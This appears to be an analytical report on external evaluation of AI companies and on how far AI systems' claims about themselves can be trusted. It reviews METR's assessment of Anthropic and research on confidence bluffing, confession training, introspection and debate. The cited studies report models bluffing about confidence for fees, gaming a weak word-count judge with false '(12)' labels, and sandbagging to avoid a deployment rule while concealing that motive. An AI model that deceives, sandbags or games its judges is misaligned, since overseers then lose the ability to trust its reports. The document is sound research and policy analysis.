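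Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models and hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it gains if companies accept this argument. The argument is still persuasive, because testing the model a company eventually sells can't show how the company monitors its unreleased ones.

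The terms of publication also changed. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a Japanese news report. A review published on October 20 followed the old terms because METR had agreed to it before the announcement. For that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but asked for no redactions.

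### Twice as fast

METR had already begun a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study ran from August 12 to October 29 and took roughly two and a half full-time METR employees. They examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

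In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main public evidence is a composite benchmark score, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval leaves out some uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR wrote that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

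Press coverage conveyed METR's main finding better than its caveats. AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate covered tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. A model could improve quickly at such tasks without improving as quickly at deciding what to research next.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If so, a finding of substantial acceleration is more credible from them than from evaluators who had predicted it, because reading ambiguous data to fit their expectations would have lowered the METR team's estimate.

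### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research applies if the company either observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress. Anthropic addressed the question in its August risk report, and METR read both the public and private versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes the first of two later statements in Anthropic's filings for its share offering.

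| Date | Source | Position on the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public report | Research is significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Anthropic's private report | Central estimate just below 2, more likely too high than too low; but plausibly above 2 overall |
| Early November | Anthropic's share filing | The company "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| November 5 | METR, on the August report | One leading indicator implied 1.97; the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold by July 15 |
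| November 5 | METR, on October | About twice the earlier rate of progress |
| November 10 | Anthropic's amended filing | It has met the threshold, because of the progress it expects |

The public sentence in August was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate of 1.97. But "not yet by a factor of 2" would also have been true of a speed-up of 1.2, so a reader could not have told that the company thought it had almost reached 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A report can mislead in this way without containing a false number, and an outsider who hasn't seen the private version is unlikely to notice.

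Anthropic thought its central estimate was probably too high, so "not yet" may have been its honest best guess. METR also agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But the public wording left out an uncertainty that Anthropic had recorded internally, which made the company look further from its threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this study, read the November findings and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the line. Four days later, Anthropic amended its filing to say that it was over the line, but "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on observations of current ones. This difference matters for the August report because the public statement was wrong if a doubling had already happened by the summer, but can stand if Anthropic only came to expect one in the fall.

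The admission was partly against Anthropic's interest, because meeting the threshold brings extra duties and invites regulation. But it came nine days before the company sold its shares, when news of very fast progress might also have attracted investors. A better reason to believe the admission is that it appeared in a filing, where false statements can lead to large damages.

### What the redactions removed

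Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

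The right to describe a redaction matters because without it, readers can't tell whether evidence was withheld or never existed. In Dye's model, this uncertainty prevents unraveling. Under these terms, a company can't easily hide the existence of important evidence, even if it withholds the contents. Still, readers could not see METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI, or its analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR also wrote that much of the missing evidence was open to several interpretations, so a different team might have interpreted it differently.

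METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Suppose a reader starts with a 30% belief that progress has doubled, and thinks a sound evaluator would report a doubling 90% of the time if it had happened and 9% of the time if it hadn't. The report should raise the reader's belief to 81%. If the reader also thinks there is a 25% chance that this evaluator would have reported a doubling regardless of the evidence, the belief should rise only to about 56%. Publishing the evidence would let the reader resolve that doubt without having to trust the evaluator.

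Readers can do some checking with what remains. Cotra calculated how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work for METR's estimate to be right. Models improve through better methods and more computing power. If only the methods have sped up, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, output grows with the square root of the work, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work.

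Cotra raised this to about ten times, because easy improvements run out sooner when research is faster. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times faster on average. The two figures are surprisingly close, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's calculation would have been consistent with a wide range of answers.

### Anthropic's case for confidentiality

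Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster. Ding's model of warnings and rivals gives this argument some support, since a lab can speed up its competitors by revealing how far ahead it is. The argument is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same secrecy protects its commercial lead.

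On November 27, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote, calling it a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

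Fear of helping competitors is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a weaker reason to stop a public body from reading it in private. Anthropic already works with the UK's AI Security Institute on the security of its models, and the institute could perhaps check METR's reasoning without publishing it. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

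Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak, and attackers target evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models in March, and had tried and failed in May to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. Evaluators can reduce this risk and still see the evidence by working on the AI company's own equipment, as METR's embedded team does.

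### Can METR be a check on Anthropic?

The newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) responds to Amodei's September proposal in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that METR is not a meaningful check, for three reasons. First, some METR staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, as METR discloses, and METR shares a research center with some of those companies' employees. Second, METR has too few staff for the job. Third, Anthropic can take back whatever authority it gives METR.

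Gyges compares METR with a financial auditor. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially, but friendship can bias a sincere person just as money can.

METR's record is some evidence of its independence from Anthropic. It has publicly called one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate, and has said that the company may have crossed a threshold when the company's public report suggested otherwise. It would have done neither if it wanted only to please Anthropic. But in each of these reviews METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk was low. An evaluator might also criticize the reasoning and endorse the conclusion to protect both its reputation and its access. METR may have been right each time, but readers will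 learn more about its independence if it ever disagrees with Anthropic about whether a model is safe.

The objection about staffing has some force. The fall study had the equivalent of two and a half people, and they worked from records and interviews without asking to use the unreleased models themselves. Six people now have much wider access, though they still have to cover a company whose models change every few months. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, as EconoTimes reports. (Hugging Face is itself in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.)

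The last objection is the hardest to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. During the fall study, Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, even though METR got more access than it had expected. Ending the arrangement would do Anthropic some harm, because people would notice and ask why. Answering questions more slowly would attract less attention, and METR would then have to decide whether complaining in public was worth the damage to the relationship.

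### Evidence, judgment and audits

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that much of the talk about auditing is premature, because AI companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify and no settled method exists for measuring the risk. Cotra therefore thinks evaluators should work like scientists, looking for evidence that nobody has yet gathered and publishing as much of it as possible. Readers would then have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wouldn't have to trust their judgment.

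Publishing the evidence behind a verdict would let outsiders check an evaluator's work. If only the verdict is published, they can't tell a rigorous evaluator from a careless or friendly one. Published evidence also lets rival companies copy safety methods that work, and brings in scientists who don't profit from faster progress. Cotra offers METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face attack as an example, though METR did not publish the prompts and code it used.

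METR's November assessment fell well short of this standard, mostly because of Anthropic's redactions. It was still useful, because without it outsiders would not have known that the private August report expressed less confidence than the public one. But to accept what it said about the causes of the speed-up, readers needed the kind of trust that Cotra wants to avoid.

Others accept that much of the evidence will stay confidential and want to make the auditors more reliable. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors with secure access to private information check developers' safety claims and compare the developers' practices with agreed standards. They define four levels of assurance, ranging from audits of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checks meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Labeling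 each audit with its level would help readers tell a limited audit from a thorough one.

Cotra's approach works best where a company can publish the evidence without much harm, as with most tests of a released model's honesty. Auditing is more useful for evidence that would help a competitor or an attacker, but the Gujarat experiment suggests that deep access won't be enough if the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

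### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

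The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

OpenAI has a stake in not looking as if it punishes people for helping an evaluator, and the researchers have a stake in clearing their names. Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something the company's rules forbid, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. Outsiders could better judge the accounts if they saw the messages, the wording of the policy and how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar information.

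The dismissals could affect evaluations even if OpenAI's account is correct. An engineer who isn't sure what the rules allow may answer only the questions an evaluator asks and not mention a problem the evaluator didn't know to ask about. A company could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing with the evaluator on what employees may disclose, and by having someone outside management review any punishment for talking to evaluators.

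### Five questions about any evaluator

The first two questions below are about the evaluator's stake, and the other three are about whether anyone could detect its effects. All five apply equally to an evaluator chosen by a campaign group that wants a frightening result.

| Question | Gujarat's reformed audits | METR's fall 2026 study of Anthropic | A stronger arrangement for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
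| Who chooses the evaluator? | The researchers, by lottery | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | A regulator assigns one from a qualified pool |
| Who pays? | A central fund, at a flat rate | Anthropic gave free use of its models but no money | A fund that all large developers pay into |
| What does the evaluator see? | The factory's emissions, which it measures itself | Internal data and interviews; Anthropic could decline requests | Whatever it asks for, including unreleased models, with a public list of refusals |
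| Who may publish? | The auditor reports to the state regulator | METR, after Anthropic's redactions, which METR may describe | The evaluator, with the full version going to a public body |
| Who checks the evaluator? | Independent teams repeat a random sample of readings | Nobody outside Anthropic with access to the same evidence | A second evaluator repeats a random part of the work |

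## Claims AI systems make about themselves

An evaluator can also question the AI model itself. Models readily answer questions about whether they are safe, how sure they are of an answer, or whether they cut corners on their last task. People will probably rely on such answers more as models take on work that nobody has time to check.

### How a model differs from a human witness

Developers train a model by rewarding some outputs over others, which shapes both how the model behaves and how it describes its behavior, and the description may not match the behavior. A developer that rewards the answer "I would never deceive a user" will tend to get a model that gives this answer, even if the rest of its training has taught it to deceive. Listeners then learn mainly what the developer wanted the model to say, so the party with a stake in the claim may be the developer.

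Suppose 99% of aligned models and 95% of misaligned ones would say they are aligned. The claim then has a likelihood ratio of 1.04, and it raises a listener's belief that a model is aligned from 80% to less than 81%. An admission of misalignment, which 5% of misaligned models and 1% of aligned ones would make, has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the listener's belief that the model is misaligned from 20% to 56%. But a developer can easily destroy this information by training its models never to make such an admission or by training them all to sound modest.

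A model may also recognize a test and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Job applicants do this too, but an employer soon sees them at work, whereas much of what outsiders know about a new model comes from tests. But researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, change one word, and inspect or alter the computation behind the answer, which they couldn't do with a human witness.

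The theory of cheap talk assumes a claimant that wants something and chooses its words to get it, and it is unclear how well this describes a language model. Models pursue goals given in their instructions, and training can leave them with tendencies nobody intended, but neither fact shows that a model has a lasting interest in what people believe about it. A false self-report could reflect strategy, ignorance or an accident of training. In all three cases, the strength of a report as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the model is to make the report if it is true than if it is false.

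### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an AI agent that has a stake because it earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task.

In the main example, a finished task is worth 1 to the user, or 0.5 after subtracting her effort if she does it herself. She can instead pay the agent 0.1 to try, a fee it keeps even if it fails. The agent succeeds at 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. It observes whether a task is easy or hard, then reports either high or low confidence to the user. Delegating is worth 0.75 to her on average for an easy task and 0.05 for a hard one, so she wants to delegate only the easy ones.

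Some agents are honest, and others are strategic and say whatever earns the most fees. Agents also differ in ability. A more able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, while a less able one finds only 20% easy. The user doesn't know whether her agent is honest or how able it is.

Suppose she thinks an agent has a 50% chance of being honest and a 50% chance of having high ability, and that strategic agents always claim high confidence. She would then hear "high" for 75 out of 100 tasks, 50 of which are easy. The agent would succeed at 62% of those 75, just above the 60% that makes delegation worthwhile, so she would delegate. If only 40% of agents were honest, the success rate would be 59% and she would do every task herself, even those an honest agent had correctly called easy.

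Arghal and colleagues prove that complete honesty is not an equilibrium. If the user believed every report, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so a strategic agent could claim high confidence on a hard task without damaging its reputation.

Repeated interaction sometimes gives the agent a reason not to bluff. Suppose there is a second round, and the user again starts at 50% on both counts. If strategic agents always bluff, one failure after a claim of high confidence lowers her belief that the agent is honest from 50% to 13%, and she stops delegating. A bluff on a hard task therefore earns a fee now but has an 85% chance of losing the next one. An agent that values the present fee at more than 0.85 times the next one bluffs on every hard task. A more patient agent bluffs on some of them. It can't stop altogether, because the user would then attribute failures to bad luck, and a bluff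 would no longer put the next fee at risk.

If the user trusts the agent enough for its reputation to survive a failure, the agent bluffs on every hard task, however patient it is. This is similar to Sobel's point that a claimant can build trust in order to exploit it.

The user learns how well the agent does a task only if she delegates it, so an agent could also hide its weakness by claiming low confidence and letting her do the work. Doing this on an easy task can benefit the agent only if she thinks fewer than half of agents are honest.

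The researchers then put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in the agent's place and told it the true chance of success. Over about 4,000 trials, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and low confidence on fewer than 2% of the easy ones. In cases where a short-sighted agent should in theory always bluff, the model bluffed 72% of the time. It fell short of 100% partly because it underestimated the user's trust. When she was certain to delegate after a "high" report, it put the chance at 68% on average.

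The prompt called the model "strategic", told it to maximize its fees, and said that a strategic agent's signal need not match the truth. The experiment therefore shows how a model acts when given a stake, and is no evidence that models have one of their own. Another version of the prompt produced bluffs on 86% of hard tasks, so the wording also mattered a lot. Still, a company that sells an agent's services could write similar instructions, or create the same incentive by training the agent to keep users engaged.

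In a second experiment, the model had to estimate how likely it was to answer real multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. It answered each question once outside the game and once as a strategic agent in its first round.

| | Asked plainly | Asked inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| How much more confident it was when right than when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
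| Answers that were correct when it claimed at least 90% confidence | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The model's overconfidence rose from about 10 points to 19. More than half of the increase came from a drop in accuracy, so bluffing explains only part of it. More seriously for a user, the model's confidence reports became less reliable for telling right answers from wrong ones. Inside the game, 56% of the reports gave exactly 100% confidence.

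Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who believed the reports in the first experiment would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. If she knew exactly how the agent bluffs, she would recover less than a third of that loss. She could not recover the rest because, however skeptical she was, she could not tell which "high" reports were true.

### When models talk to each other

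The audience for a model's claims is often another model. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open-weight models play ten rounds of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In half of the 19,200 pairings, the models exchanged non-binding, one-sentence messages before each round.

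The models changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. With messages, they also cooperated more and earned higher scores. The effect was significant in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and was reversed in five, all of which presented the game as a social or team situation.

Lorè and colleagues measured how consistently the models acted, not whether they kept their word, so the results don't show that the messages told each model what the other would do. The messages may partly have interrupted a mechanical habit. Without them, one of the four models, Qwen, switched actions 94% of the time, and it did so almost every round even in a game where one action was always better. When the researchers replayed decisions from these games with unrelated filler text in place of the partner's message, the filler steadied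 another model, Falcon, about as much as the real message had. Qwen responded more to the real message than to the filler, so the content mattered in its case. At least in models of this size, which are far behind the best ones, a message can change what the receiving model does without informing it of anything.

### Training models to confess

Developers can try to remove a model's incentive to misreport its behavior. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to add a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the model was meant to follow and states whether it did. An AI judge scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and receives more for admitting it.

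In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure appears to be a share of all cases, not of violations, so if the model broke its instructions in 20% of cases, it failed to confess 22% of its violations.

Confessions also need a judge, and a model might learn to fool it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that admitting the truth is usually easier than fooling the judge. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance, so the model does best by using the trick. If the confession judge would accept a false denial 50% of the time and an admission with evidence 80% of the time, the model then does best by confessing.

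An experiment with a judge that was bad at counting words supports this. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and learned to put "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. The judge got worse at spotting these failures as training went on. The same weak judge graded the model's confessions, yet the model came to admit nearly all of its failures.

According to OpenAI, most of the missed confessions came from real confusion about the instructions or about whether the model had made a mistake. However, on a test for sandbagging (doing badly on purpose), confessions seemed to get worse after training. The model admitted that it had given wrong answers, but often left out that it did so to avoid a rule against deploying it if it scored above 50%. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but a safety evaluator would most want to know the motive. They also concede that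 a model may confess honestly to what people ask about without disclosing what nobody thought to ask.

OpenAI tested its own method at a modest scale and calls it a proof of concept. The method also depends on the developer not using confessions to decide which behaviors to train away. If a company did, admitting to a behavior would again have a downside for the model, and nobody knows whether a model would respond to that.

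Training a model to make a habit of honesty takes less work. For *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers trained models on 770 short examples in which a user asks whether the previous answer was true and the model answers honestly. Afterward, the models were much more likely to admit to hidden objectives. However, the researchers had assigned those objectives in the instructions, and a model might find it harder to report one it had picked up in training.

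How often a model admits failure can also vary by chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. In another set of runs, they changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which alters tiny rounding errors, and the admission rate still ranged from 19% to 85%.

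This is hard to call strategic, because the reward didn't depend on admitting failure, so small accidents decided whether the habit survived. The model's use of a polite phrase unrelated to failure drifted in the same way, but became almost perfectly predictable once the researchers gave the model a clear rule for when to use it. Penalizing the model for drifting from its original way of responding to failure also made admissions more consistent, though it made the small models solve fewer puzzles. Evidence that one version of a model admits its mistakes is therefore weak evidence about whether the next version will, even if the two score the same on every test of ability.

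### Checking reports against known internal facts

Even an honest model can report accurately on itself only if it has some way of knowing its own states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that seemed to have such knowledge but probably didn't. Researchers asked the model to estimate its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. It generally said "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. A different model could judge the temperature just as well from the same text.

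A better test changes something inside the model without changing the text it reads. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the internal pattern for a concept to a model's computation and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual, which it sometimes did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that when the concept was text in capital letters, the model described an "overly intense, high-volume concept". Lindsey acknowledges that the setting is artificial, and the injected concept might have shaped the model's words without the model noticing it.

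*Latent Introspection* (2026) addresses part of that objection. The researchers removed the injected concept before asking about it and kept the visible conversation identical. Models still reported an injection 21.1 percentage points more often on average, compared with 0.24 points for random noise of the same strength. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) goes further and identifies internal components that influence whether a model reports a change and where it locates the change.

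*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found the opposite in eight open-weight models. In more than 78,000 measurements, Ferrara compared runs with altered computation to unaltered runs. The models' reports distinguished the two 50.07% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The information was available for the models to report, since a simple statistical tool that read their internal activity detected the change with 96% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. A model that Ferrara had trained for the task classified all 200 test runs correctly. One model without this training always gave the same answer to "did anything change?", but gave it with lower confidence when something had changed.

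The two sets of results may differ because Ferrara's models were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, while Lindsey tested Anthropic's commercial models. For now, measuring what is happening inside a model usually works better than asking the model. Written reasoning has a similar weakness. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the right answer. The models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

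### Comparing what models say with what they do

Detecting an injected concept is also very different from knowing how often one would lie under pressure. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict their own behavior. They measured how models from six developers behaved on nine sets of tests, which covered behaviors such as lying, cheating and giving in to a user who wrongly objects. They then asked each model to predict how often it would show these behaviors in different situations, and correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

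| Basis for predicting a model's behavior | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its prediction about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
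| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

The models seemed to know something about how AI systems behave, but very little about how they differed from other AI systems. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answer more flattering. Working from a description, models predicted rates of harmful behavior for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than the rates they predicted for AI agents in general. The most advanced models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge, though the data could not rule out a small one.

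However, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites work in which models trained to predict their own behavior did so more accurately than other models trained to predict that same behavior. Blandfort and Pawar also found that training helped, but only for the kind of prediction the model had practiced. Training also changed the model's behavior, so its new predictions partly described how it had behaved before.

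This comparison assumes that the tests captured each model's real behavior, but Blandfort and Pawar could not tell whether the models recognized the tests. If a model behaved well only because it spotted the test, its prediction that it would behave worse would count as an error even though it was right about ordinary use. Even so, a model's statement that it would not do something seems to offer little reassurance after these results. When a model can't be measured directly, Blandfort and Pawar recommend using the measured behavior of a similar model or asking about AI agents in general.

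### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. The hope is that each model, like opposing human experts, will expose what the other leaves out. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018.

In the best-known experiment, from 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and AI judges did so 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Part of the gain came from letting the debaters quote the story and showing the judges which quotations were real. The same year, a Google DeepMind team found that debate helped less reliably when the debaters had no hidden text to quote.

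In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how well a chain of trusted models, each checking a stronger one, would oversee a system far more capable than the first model in the chain. At a gap in ability that would let the stronger of two chess players score about 91%, the estimated success rate was 52% in a debate game and less than 14% in three other games. The rates were lower at larger gaps.

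Debate is harder to apply to a claim like "I am aligned" than to a question about a story, because the opponent needs evidence that the judge can check and has no text to quote. If the opponent is a copy of the same model, it may have the same blind spot about itself. Training debaters to win rewards them for persuading the judge, which improves honesty only if the judge finds true arguments easier to believe than false ones.

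### Making promises that an AI system can believe

People may want to make claims that AI systems can trust, for instance that a model will receive something it wants if it reveals that its goals differ from its developer's. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that a model has good reason to doubt such an offer, because people control what it sees and remembers and routinely test it with invented scenarios. If 99 of every 100 such offers were tests with no reward, a model that knew this should value a promised reward of 100 at about 1.

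The post makes three proposals, which a company could combine. The first is never to deceive AI systems about deals. A company would list the situations in which it might need a model's trust, such as paying for evidence of misalignment or for an honest effort on a capability test, and would not lie in those situations or stage fake versions of them. It could still invent other kinds of scenarios. The boundary is vague, as the post admits, and researchers would have to give up some useful experiments.

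The second is an "honesty string", a piece of text that the company promises to use only when everything it tells the model is true. The company would block outside users from entering the string, so that they could not use it to make their own claims credible. Redwood Research knows of no way for a model to verify a secret cryptographic key without relying on outside tools, which someone could tamper with, so using a key instead may not be safer.

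The third is a promise by the company to compensate a model for any harm it suffered by helping people, especially if someone had deceived it at the time. The company would save the model and work out later what it owed. The compensation would need a limit, because no company could fairly compensate a model that had given up an 80% chance of taking over the world.

All three depend on the model believing that the company made the promise and will keep it. Making the promise public gives the company a reason to keep it, since breaking it would be embarrassing. Online discussion of the promise would also end up in later models' training data, and a capable model might be able to tell that so much varied discussion was hard to fake. I find this plausible but far from certain, because the company also chooses the training data.

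Redwood Research's review of past experiments shows what keeping such a policy would involve. In one experiment, researchers offered a model a deal for confessing and did nothing when it confessed, which would break the policy. In a later one, Ryan Greenblatt offered Claude a deal to reveal its disagreement with its training and kept the main promises, although the prompt still contained false statements.

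The proposals only require people to believe that later models might have interests, not that current ones do. If models are rewarded for saying "I am misaligned", an aligned model that wanted the reward would say it too, and the admission would lose much of its value as evidence. Redwood Research therefore wants such claims to come with evidence that people can evaluate.

### AI systems as assessors

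Models are often better at assessing other models than themselves. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models their own test records and asked them to predict their behavior on related tests, the predictions correlated with the results at 0.19 on average. Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records correlated at 0.28. The advantage came from access to the records and greater detachment, either of which would also help a human assessor.

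AI judges have their own biases. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that language models rated their own text above other writers' text that people considered equally good, and that models better at recognizing their own writing favored it more. But Blandfort and Pawar cite a 2025 study of ten models that rarely identified their own text better than chance. A judge could still prefer a familiar style without knowing whose it is. OpenAI's word-counting judge had a different weakness, since it accepted a label in place of what it was supposed to count.

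These biases matter because AI systems already help produce the evidence about AI safety. Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that it had used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested that same model and to analyze the results. The company recognized that a misaligned model could influence its own tests this way, but did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6. METR used Anthropic's models for data analysis while assessing Anthropic.

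*Strangers to Themselves* is a less worrying example. Blandfort and Pawar studied Claude Sonnet 5, among other models, and used Claude Code to write software, run experiments, help interpret results, draft text and audit the paper's claims. They made the design and statistical decisions themselves, fixed their main claims before scoring the final tests, and published the code that generates every number. A reader who distrusts Claude can therefore rerun the analysis without it, which few readers could do with a developer's safety report.

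Developers can also test an AI assessor before they rely on it, by planting known flaws in the material it reviews and hiding which model wrote that material. Adding a second assessor helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two assessors each miss 10% of flaws independently, together they miss 1%, but two copies of the same model could miss nearly the same 10%. A model from another company would probably share fewer of those errors, though companies train their models on much of the same text.
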